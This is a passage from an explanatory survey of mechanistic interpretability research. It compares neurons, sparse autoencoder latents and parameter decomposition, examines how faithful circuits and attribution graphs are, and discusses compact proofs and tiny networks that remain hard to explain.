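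The components performed much worse when the search for damaging combinations ran longer, even though the search weakened only components marked as unimportant. The researchers measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. The last figure is far worse than that of a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, which would score at most about 10.8.

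Bushnaq and colleagues expect better training to make the decomposition more robust, but they don't think it should withstand every attack. Thousands of components may each have a tiny effect on a token where they aren't needed, and a long search can make those effects add up. These effects resemble the interference weights that Olah and colleagues described, which are accidental links between unrelated features that share dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that these components are slightly involved in the output, so a description that leaves them out is only mostly faithful. They consider this worthwhile because the description becomes far shorter and fails only in very rare cases.

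If they are right, part of the remainder comes from the network itself and would remain even with better units. Nobody has measured how large that part is. Interference and flaws in the decomposition both contribute to the poor results after long searches, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Whether neurons were the right units after all

Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, 15 October 2026) that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. If he is right, the floor on SAE error matters less, because researchers could study a network's own neurons without a dictionary. IBTimes UK points out that he co-wrote a 2020 paper that treated neurons as the building blocks of image models, and that his later work at OpenAI helped persuade people that most neurons couldn't be interpreted.

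In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Wes Gurnee and colleagues found clear examples of both single-meaning neurons and superposition in language models.

Cammarata contrasts two explanations for neurons that respond to several things. In superposition, unrelated things share a neuron because they seldom occur together. In what he calls recursive generalisation, a neuron starts with one pattern and adds others, each related to one it already detects. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his example of a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last patterns would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

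Another neuron, in a large recent language model, responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali text and to strings in Base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had found an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the strings, they were "pr" words, and a translation of the Bengali pointed to the same pattern. He also now thinks the famous cat-and-car neuron in an image classifier detects V shapes, and he reports that the same classifier has more than a hundred neurons that respond to a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. He advises trying to describe a neuron without using groups of nouns.

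A third explanation needs neither superposition nor generalisation. Shi and colleagues note that neurons can respond to several features merely because the features don't line up with them. In a layer with two neurons and two features at right angles, each neuron responds to only one feature if each feature lines up with one neuron. If both features are turned by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both, although the features are still at right angles.

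Whether neurons have one meaning or several therefore doesn't settle whether superposition exists. The small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has 12,288 neurons, which all add their outputs to the same 768 numbers. At most 768 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another, so the neurons' effects would overlap there even if each neuron had exactly one meaning.

### What counts as one main job

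Cammarata's main figures are about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B and about 70% of the neurons sampled from GPT-2 XL, and both depend heavily on what counts as one job.

In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, a neuron's main job can have small related offshoots. Cammarata also recommends that when a neuron has two or three meanings, researchers treat them as a related group. By that standard, the neuron for "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" presumably has one job, but a stricter reader could count two or three. Neel Nanda's complaint that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely is about choices like this.

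Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure. IBTimes UK reports that rounded shapes push the V-shape neuron in the opposite direction, so its two poles respond to different shapes and each can count as clean, meaning it has one main function. If 90% of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would be clean at both.

Sample size is a smaller concern, because with 500 neurons the sampling error on the 70% for GPT-2 XL is about four percentage points either way. The model hasn't changed since Cammarata's 2023 figure of 1.7%, so the rise must come from better tools, a more generous standard, or both. The percentages don't show how much each contributed.

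A blind test would help, because the judge never sees a label and so nobody can interpret the label loosely to make it fit. In one such test, Bushnaq and colleagues gave an AI judge several texts that activated a component and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Their components did about as well as ordinary transcoder latents, but only after the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

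Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and the audit of language models preliminary. He says that he found similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, including Kimi K3, and that a technical companion paper will give the details. That paper had not appeared when IBTimes UK reported on the essay.

Some people at OpenAI called the essay a historic moment. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Mowshowitz quotes one observer who summarized their view, including Leo Gao's, as "fine". Mowshowitz thinks the work reveals something important about how language models form, if it holds up, but he doesn't think interpretability will soon be solved. Dean Ball, who welcomed the essay in Hyperdimensional, cautioned that Cammarata might be wrong, or might be right about neurons but wrong about what follows from that.

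### Why a labelled neuron is not an explained computation

A label describes when a neuron is active, but an explanation of the computation also has to show what made it active and what it does next. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale that runs from showing that a feature is present in the activations to explaining the network's computation. Claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour, because a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well.

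A neuron labeled "plural subject" may not drive a later neuron labeled "plural verb comes next", even though the labels suggest that it does. The later neuron might get its information from an attention head, or from a neuron that responds to the word "they". In the small model from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a neuron in the last layer could get input from 9,216 neurons in earlier layers, as well as from the attention heads. Researchers can read all the weights involved, but the neuron's activity may depend on hundreds of small contributions that no pair of labels would suggest.

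Weak activity causes a similar problem. People usually label a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it most. Suppose a neuron activates at 5 on ten tokens that fit its label and at 0.2 on a thousand tokens that don't. The strong activations add up to 50 and the weak ones to 200, so most of what the neuron adds to the network would fall outside its label. Nanda's objection that it is hard to guarantee a complete picture of a neuron therefore applies even if the label is correct.

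Cammarata, quoted by Mowshowitz, answers part of this by comparing interpretability to a crossword, in which every solved clue constrains the rest. Larger models also seem to have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. He therefore thinks that mapping a whole network may be easier than finding one vague concept in it, such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller parts. He calls the final step of his argument, that neurons might be most of what researchers need, "highly speculative". Researchers could easily test the crossword comparison by hiding some of the labels in a well-mapped layer and checking whether the neighbouring labels and the weights let them predict the hidden labels better than chance.

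Parameter decomposition has the same gap. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how information flows between their components on particular prompts, but they say this doesn't yet explain the model's computation. When several components feed into the same neuron, its response depends on their total and can't be divided neatly among them. An early investigation suggested these interactions may be simpler than the worst case, though the researchers call this far from definitive.

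Balsam expects that no single kind of unit will work everywhere. In The Cognitive Revolution, he predicts that researchers will use small groups of directions for the activations that pass between layers and parameter decomposition for attention, while the neuron layers are already fairly tractable. A combined explanation would have to translate between units wherever one part of the network feeds into another. Researchers would also need to test each part separately as well as the whole, because a set of replacements can produce good predictions even when each one is wrong about its own layer, as happened with the transcoders that compensated for one another's errors.

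## How much of a behaviour circuits account for

Researchers who study how a network's parts work together usually examine one behaviour at a time. They propose a circuit, ablate the rest of the network and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Published scores go back to 2022, so comparing them can show whether circuits have become more faithful, if the scores measure the same thing.

### Two early circuits

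*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang and colleagues, describes the best-known early circuit. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they grouped into seven types.

Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" appears twice. Previous-token heads and induction heads detect the same repetition in another way. S-inhibition (subject-inhibition) heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it into the prediction. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and backup name movers take over if the main ones stop working.

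Wang and colleagues scored the circuit by its logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. In the full model, the logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the wrong one, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. With only the circuit's heads working normally, the difference was 3.10 (odds of about 22 to 1), or 87% of the original. The neuron layers kept running, so leaving them out of the explanation didn't lower its score. Wang and colleagues also searched for and found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, so the circuit was incomplete by the stricter standard.

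In the same year, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried causal scrubbing on induction heads in a small model with two attention layers and no neuron layers. When "Aunt" appears again in a text that earlier contained "Aunt Sally", an induction head finds the token that followed the first "Aunt" and predicts "Sally". The researchers turned this account into a precise hypothesis about which information reaches the head by which route. They replaced all the other information with activations from other texts. If the hypothesis is right, the model's predictions should hardly get worse.

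The first version recovered about 35% of the loss on text where induction tends to help. It was too strict, partly because it assumed that the head could get the current token's identity only from the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it on entering the network. Heads in the first layer can also attend to the current token and pass on the same information in another form. When the researchers allowed for routes like this one, the share recovered rose to about 86%.

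This is the clearest case of steady improvement in the field, because the model, the text and the test stayed the same while the hypothesis changed. But each refinement also made the hypothesis longer. A hypothesis that allowed every possible route would have recovered 100% of the loss without explaining anything.

### How the test affects the score

Joseph Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 how much published scores depend on the ablation, and concluded that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. For example, if researchers replace the activations of the heads outside the circuit with their averages over similar sentences, those averages still contain the information that a name should come next. If they set the activations to zero instead, the circuit has to supply that information itself.

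*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) measures how often the worse of two circuits gets the higher score. In one of its tests, the greater-than task, a model has to complete a phrase such as "the war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. The worse circuit got the higher faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs under resample ablation and in 53.4% under zero ablation, which is slightly worse than choosing at random. In the pairs that were ranked wrongly under zero ablation, the higher-ranked circuit scored about 26 percentage points lower on a separate measure of quality than an alternative of the same size. Some circuits got a higher faithfulness score than a reference circuit with a known mechanism, although they reproduced much less of the model's behaviour.

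How much of a behaviour a circuit accounts for also depends on how the behaviour is measured. Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 60% and "John" 3%, while a circuit gives them 2% and 0.1%. "Mary" is 20 times as likely as "John" in both cases, so the logit difference is the same and the circuit gets a perfect score, even though it gives about 98% of the probability to other words. KL divergence, which compares all the probabilities and is 0 for a perfect match, would be at least 1.8 here. It is therefore harder for a circuit to score well on KL divergence than on the logit difference, which Wang and colleagues used.

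Networks can also compensate for parts that researchers remove, which is called self-repair. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only about 5%, because the backup heads became more active. In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found that some self-repair happens without backup heads. Before a model calculates its output, it divides its activations by their overall size. Removing a head can make that size smaller, so the division magnifies the remaining activations. This effect compensated for up to 30% of a head's direct contribution.

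Self-repair can make an important part look unimportant. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference, and head B adds nothing while A is working but 2.5 when A is missing. Removing A lowers the difference by only 0.5. A circuit containing only A has a faithfulness of 1, and a circuit containing only B has a faithfulness of 0.83, so two circuits with no heads in common both seem to explain most of the behaviour. Researchers can resolve this by describing the backup too, but then the explanation has to include behaviour that occurs only when the network is damaged.

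### Circuits made of latents

An attention head may do many unrelated jobs, so knowing that it belongs to a circuit doesn't fully explain what it contributes. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of attention heads. They studied Pythia-70M, a small language model, on four kinds of sentence where a verb must agree with its subject. In one kind, a relative clause separates the two, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must match "athlete", not "managers".

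Each latent at each position in the sentence counted as one node of the circuit, as did the residual error of each SAE. On average, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Marks and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't fair, because an error node carries a whole list of numbers and a neuron carries only one.

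They therefore tested the circuits without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for the attention and neuron layers did limited damage, but removing those for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be. The SAEs for the residual stream explained between 85% and 96% of the variance after each of the six layers. If the losses multiplied from layer to layer, only about 57% of the variance would be left at the end. This is a rough calculation, because variance is not the same as behaviour.

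The circuit that the researchers interpreted in detail was much less faithful than their best ones. To limit its size, they kept only the nodes with the strongest effects on sentences with a relative clause. The remaining 86 nodes had a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning they accounted for only about a fifth of the behaviour. This score didn't cover the first two layers, which the researchers left intact because those layers mostly handle specific words. The nodes formed a sensible algorithm in which some latents detected whether the subject was singular or plural and promoted matching verbs, while others detected the relative clause and helped carry that information past it.

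The parts the circuit did include seem to have been real, since it shared more than 85% of its latents with a circuit for sentences in which a prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". This supports the optimists' view that work on one behaviour can help explain another.

The labels were also useful in practice. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise people's professions from their biographies, but it mostly learned to recognise gender. They read through the 67 latents in its circuit and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to the profession, which raised the classifier's accuracy on professions from 62% to 88.5%. Removing the 55 latents with the strongest measured effect on gender worked equally well, but identifying those latents requires extra labelled data.

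### How attribution graphs work

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a method that starts from a single prompt and doesn't require researchers to guess the circuit in advance. They developed it at Anthropic on an 18-layer language model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. It has five steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can add to the output of their own layer and every later one, to reproduce the outputs of all the neuron layers.
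2. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, meaning how strongly each head attends to each earlier token. Keep these patterns fixed from then on.
3. Add error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.
4. Calculate how much each node contributes to each later one. The result is an attribution graph, which runs from the tokens of the prompt to the predicted token.
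5. Remove the nodes and connections with little influence, group latents that play similar roles, and test the result by changing those latents in the original model.

Step 4 is simple because everything that could make the contributions interact is either fixed or inside a latent. The total input to a latent t is a plain sum over the earlier nodes s:

input to t = sum of (strength of s × weight from s to t)

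One of the prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completed with "DAG". In the graph, latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activated latents that promote the word's first letter, and these combined to promote "DAG". When the researchers suppressed the latents for one of the words, the latents for its first letter weakened, as expected from the graph.

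Because the error nodes guarantee a match, Ameisen and colleagues also ran a harder test without them, replacing the 18-layer model's neurons with latents. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest ones. With ten million latents, the most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases.

### Why the scores rose

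Ameisen and colleagues scored their graphs in two ways. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt without meeting an error node. Graph completeness gives partial credit for partly traced paths, by measuring the share of the direct input to the important nodes that comes from latents or tokens instead of error nodes. It is a different measure from the completeness of a circuit, where a low score is better. If every path has two steps and error nodes supply 20% of the input at each step, graph completeness is 0.80, but the replacement score is only 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64.

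Neither score measures the share of behaviour that a circuit accounts for, because both treat positive and negative influences alike and neither involves removing anything from the model. The table compares ordinary transcoders, which Ameisen and colleagues trained separately for each layer, with a cross-layer transcoder. The per-layer transcoders together had ten million latents, as did the cross-layer transcoder.

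| | Separate transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Graph completeness | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Mean path length | 3.7 steps | 2.3 steps |

The replacement score rose by nearly two-thirds, while graph completeness hardly changed. The difference in path length may explain why. As a rough calculation, suppose each step has the same chance p of avoiding an error node, independently of the others, and every path has the mean length L. Then:

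replacement score = p^L

This gives p = 0.37^(1/3.7), or about 0.76, for the separate transcoders, and p = 0.61^(1/2.3), or about 0.81, for the cross-layer one. If paths had become shorter but p had stayed at 0.76, the replacement score would still have risen from 0.37 to about 0.54. Shorter paths could therefore account for roughly 70% of the rise from 0.37 to 0.61.

Real paths vary in length and their errors are probably not independent, so the exact share is uncertain. But the estimates of 0.76 and 0.81 are close to the measured values for graph completeness, which is also a kind of average over single steps. This makes it more likely that most of the improvement came from having fewer steps.

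Having fewer steps is an advantage if the missing steps were repetitions. For one prompt, separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain in which latents for Copenhagen kept activating more latents for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole chain with latents in the first layer. The chain may have existed because models often have to amplify old information to keep new information from obscuring it, and a reader loses little by skipping that amplification.

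However, the chain also contained a latent for Denmark, and the latents for the city and the country reinforced each other. The shorter cross-layer graph didn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works the same way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model reaches its answer. A change of method can therefore raise the replacement score while making the explanation less faithful to the network.

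### How many nodes a reader needs

Full attribution graphs can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Removing the weakest parts usually reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of connections about 500-fold, while graph completeness falls by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues published several versions of one graph, for a prompt similar to the one about the National Digital Analytics Group. Here the removed nodes count as errors:

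| Nodes kept | Graph completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

The table is a small example of the curve of fidelity against length. Between 27 and 55 nodes, each extra percentage point of completeness takes about two more nodes, while between 137 and 236 it takes about 25. Some of this flattening is inevitable, because the procedure keeps the most influential nodes first. The explanation also takes more work than the table shows, since somebody has to interpret every node.

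The diagrams that most people see are even smaller. Researchers draw them by hand from the trimmed graphs, with a box for each group of similar latents. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as latents that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. The published scores therefore apply only to the graphs, which few people could take in.

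### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as given, so they show what information an attention head moved but not why it attended to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this makes the graphs "essentially useless". When "Aunt" appears for the second time in a text, for example, the graph shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. The causal scrubbing hypothesis from 2022 had explained why the head attended to the earlier "Sally".

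Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to latents that mark the correct option, but not to anything that showed how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Fixed attention patterns don't count as errors in either score, so a graph can score well and still miss the crucial step. Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit has the opposite gap, because they explained attention heads and took the neuron layers as given. So comparing the circuit's 87% with a replacement score of 0.61 would be misleading even if the two scores were defined the same way.

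In principle, researchers can explain an attention pattern by splitting it into contributions from pairs of latents, one at the token a head attends from and one at the token it attends to. But with about 100 active latents at each token, there are 10,000 pairs for every two tokens, and each head weighs them differently. Several heads may also perform a single function together. Anthropic researchers tried this pairwise approach later in 2025, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Parameter decomposition has since offered another way to study attention, because its components can span several heads.

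Error nodes can hide the rest of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, presumably because the transcoder had seen little text like this in training, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive latents, although a model sometimes gives an answer because something has switched a latent off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, latents for familiar names suppress others that lead the model to say it can't answer.

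More generally, the transcoder may reproduce a layer's output by different steps from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in the model and in its transcoder version, with error nodes included. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The differences then grew from layer to layer. Larger dictionaries reproduced activations better but did slightly worse on this test.

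Tests of particular graphs were more encouraging. Across 20 prompts, the influence that a graph assigned to one latent over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent. Some of this agreement is to be expected because, with attention fixed, changing a latent almost has to affect the latents directly connected to it as the graph predicts. Only the later, indirect effects provide a real test.

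### Success on a quarter of prompts

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed latents for Dallas activating latents for Texas, which combined with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". When they replaced the Texas latents with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, though the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

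Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even these successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that their published cases are a biased sample. The estimate depends on what the researchers found satisfying and which prompts they chose, so it isn't a fidelity score. It does show that the method failed more often than the published examples suggest. It doesn't show why, since a missing attention pattern, a large error node and a graph too complicated to read would all count as failures.

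### Work since 2025

Newer studies haven't settled whether circuits are becoming more faithful, because they use different scores and tasks. They do show that finding circuits is getting easier. *MechRL* (2026) describes an AI agent that learned to find circuits in GPT-2 small by removing one connection after another. Its reward depended on a score that compares the circuit's KL divergence with the divergence after cutting every connection:

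faithfulness = 1 − (divergence with only the circuit ÷ divergence with every connection cut)

After training on twelve behaviours, the same agent found a faithful circuit for each and also succeeded on a behaviour it hadn't seen. This makes it easier to search for circuits in a model from 2019, but it doesn't show whether the approach works on models thousands of times larger. Researchers also still have to interpret the important connections once they are found.

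*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests whether circuits do better than chance by comparing each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Every circuit beat all 100. This rules out that almost any subset would work, but the test is easy to pass because a random set of connections is unlikely to include a complete path through the network.

Common benchmarks would make progress easier to measure. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, tests circuit-finding methods on the same models and tasks. Barez and colleagues have since proposed a shared framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms. But a benchmark that uses a single ablation can still give high scores to the wrong circuits, as the results on the greater-than task show.

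*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also reopens the question of which units to use. It returns to the grammar tasks that Marks and colleagues used and compares neurons with SAE latents at several places in a model. Marks and colleagues had counted any single number in the activations as a neuron, including those in the outputs of whole layers, where many neurons' effects overlap. The newer paper also tests individual neurons before their outputs are mixed together, and finds that circuits are sparse in neurons too. The apparent advantage of latents in 2024 may therefore have come partly from where the researchers looked for neurons.

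Circuits made of neurons need no error nodes, but the neurons still need interpreting. Marks and colleagues asked people with machine learning experience to rate how interpretable the parts of their grammar circuit were. Latents scored 62 out of 100 and neurons scored 30. Those were neurons in the broader sense, so the score may be too low for the ones inside the neuron layers. If Nick Cammarata's figures for neurons with one main function are right, circuits like these could be readable without error nodes.

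## Whether networks contain structure with no short description

Nobody has a complete explanation of a language model, so nobody knows how much of what circuits miss is impossible to explain. Very small networks allow a more direct test because researchers can try to explain everything in them. Whatever they still can't explain may be a network limit, meaning structure with no description much shorter than itself.

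### A network that adds on a clock face

The best-known attempt concerns modular addition, or clock arithmetic. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 = 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that learned to add this way. The networks first memorised their training examples and only much later got new sums right, a delay researchers call grokking.

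The trained network treats each number as a position on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps:

1. For a few frequencies ω, look up cos(ωa) and sin(ωa) for the first number a, and do the same for the second number b. Each ω is a multiple of 2π/113, so going 113 hours forward leads back to the same point.
2. Combine them with the identities cos(ω(a+b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb) and sin(ω(a+b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb).
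3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(ω(a+b−c)), using a similar identity.
4. Add up the scores from all the frequencies and choose the c with the highest total.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. But with a single frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. Several frequencies work better because a wrong answer that scores high at one usually scores low at others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that these networks use three to eight.

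A table of all the sums would have 12,769 entries, while the algorithm can be written in four lines plus a short list of frequencies. Nanda and colleagues checked the algorithm by ablating individual frequencies, and wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered it. They also found that training first built up the general algorithm and then removed the memorised answers. A faithful description of the network partway through training would therefore have needed a list of memorised sums that the finished network no longer used.

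For one step, Nanda and colleagues knew what the neuron layer contributed but not how. The identities in step 2 multiply cosines and sines, but a neuron can only add its inputs and apply a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a test that reveals such gaps. They turn an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy over all possible inputs is at least some number. A good explanation allows a short proof and a tight bound, one close to the true accuracy. They measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out.

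Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof extremely long. A shorter proof has to use facts about how the network works. Wherever the explanation leaves a value unspecified, the proof must assume the value that would lower accuracy the most. Mean ablation instead substitutes an average, which may happen to do no harm to accuracy.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no neuron layers. The networks read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. They attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, so if the two largest numbers are 50 and 49, they get roughly 77% and 23% of the attention.

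The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, which used this explanation to different extents. Three of them show the pattern:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Free numbers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

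The "direct path" is the route by which the last number in the sequence affects the output without going through attention. The last column shows how many values someone would still have to measure after accepting the explanation. Splitting the network into paths makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Using the rest of the explanation makes the proof another 16 times shorter but lowers the guarantee to 70%.

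Understanding the network better improved the bound even without a longer proof. The 70% proof relies partly on the fact that some quantities in the network hardly vary with certain inputs. A proof of about the same length that doesn't use this fact guarantees only 35%. The bounds were also tighter for networks that the explanation fitted better, which were those where attention depended more purely on the size of the number.

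These proofs are much shorter than a table of the network's outputs, which would contain 2³⁰ numbers. They are less impressive compared with the network itself, which has only 8,320 weights, or about 2¹³. Much of their remaining length came from the copying step. Gross and colleagues didn't understand how the network copies 64 different numbers through a layer with 32 dimensions, so they had to work out the step's full table of 4,096 entries.

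### Noise with no apparent structure

The most serious obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The table that determines attention in these networks is a product of several matrices, each a very simple matrix plus a small error. In the real network, these errors stay small when the matrices are multiplied together, but the researchers could not explain why. When they simplified each matrix separately in a proof, they therefore had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

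For example, suppose a calculation adds up 1,024 errors, each of size 0.01. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 0.32. If all the signs are the same, it is 10.24, which is 32 times as large. Three such stages could make the worst case about 33,000 times the typical one.

Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors fail to build up across layers. If so, the network itself would limit proofs, but not necessarily ordinary explanations. Someone who only wants to predict what the network usually does can measure the noise, find that it is small and leave it out. The researchers suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

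### Floors that gave way

In a 2023 study, Zhong and colleagues described the neuron layer of a network trained on modular addition by trying every input, which amounts to copying out the layer's behaviour. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), by Chun Hei Yip and colleagues, offers a compressed explanation in which the layer performs numerical integration, approximating the area under a curve with many thin rectangles.

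It applies to a variant of the algorithm that starts by adding the two numbers' positions on the circle. A neuron with phase φ then receives an input proportional to cos(φ + ω(a+b)/2). Over a full circle of phases,

∫ ReLU(cos(φ + ω(a+b)/2)) × cos(2φ + ωc) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(a+b−c))

The right-hand side is the score from step 3. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, and if the phases are spread around the circle, the rectangles add up to roughly the right area. The real score also includes a factor that depends on a − b, but this factor is the same for every candidate answer at a given frequency. One formula and a list of phases can therefore replace a separate explanation for each neuron.

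*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks that learn modular multiplication rely on only a few frequencies when analysed with the Fourier transform suited to multiplication. Earlier studies had used the transform suited to addition. They found that the networks used all the frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm.

The network turns multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. On a clock with seven hours, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, and then they repeat. To multiply 2 (3²) by 4 (3⁴), the network can add the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1. This is correct because 2 × 4 is 8, which wraps around to 1 on this clock. The network did have a short description, but in terms that nobody had tried.

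A similar change of terms helped explain networks trained on group operations, such as combining two shuffles. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai and colleagues, 2023) extends the modular-addition algorithm by replacing rotations with larger matrices. In this account, the network multiplies the matrices for two shuffles and picks the shuffle whose matrix matches the result. Stander and colleagues proposed a rival account based on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of the group.

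The two accounts can be reconciled, because matrices and cosets can describe the same structure. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) bases its explanation on finite sets of vectors that the matrices only rearrange, just as turning a triangle rearranges its corners. The moves that take one particular corner to another form a coset. Wu and colleagues also converted their explanation into compact proofs, which is a more demanding test than checking whether it is a plausible account of the weights.

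In each of these cases, a remainder that looked patternless or contradictory turned out to have a pattern. But the conditions favoured finding one. The tasks come from algebra, mathematicians had already developed the right tools, and specialists spent years studying networks that do nothing else. Nothing comparable exists for tasks such as telling a joke or judging whether a contract is fair.

### Tiny networks that remain unexplained

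The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that studies how to explain neural networks mathematically, has collected networks that are hard to explain despite being small. ARC's *AlgZoo*, which Jacob Hilton presented in January 2026, contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The task ARC has studied most is finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

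ARC requires an explanation to let someone estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without testing the network on examples. Describing what each part does is not enough. For a full understanding, ARC also counts "surprise" in bits, adding to the total each time the explanation relies on an unlikely fact about the weights. The total should not exceed the number of bits of selection that training applied to the network.

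The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 weights and compares two numbers. Because it uses ReLU, its possible inputs divide into six regions, and the output follows a simple formula within each one. In four regions the formula always gives the right answer. In the other two, its accuracy depends on two coefficients being almost equal, and they agree to about 1 part in 2,048. From this ARC calculated an error rate of 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons in the first four regions, and 22 for the near-equality in the other two.

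Checking every region wouldn't work for much deeper networks, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. For a network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and reached what it considers more or less a full understanding.

The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 weights and is still unexplained. It reads ten numbers one at a time, updates 16 neurons after each, and finds the second-largest with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out approximately what five of the neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number before the latest one, and another measures how much the latest number raised the maximum.

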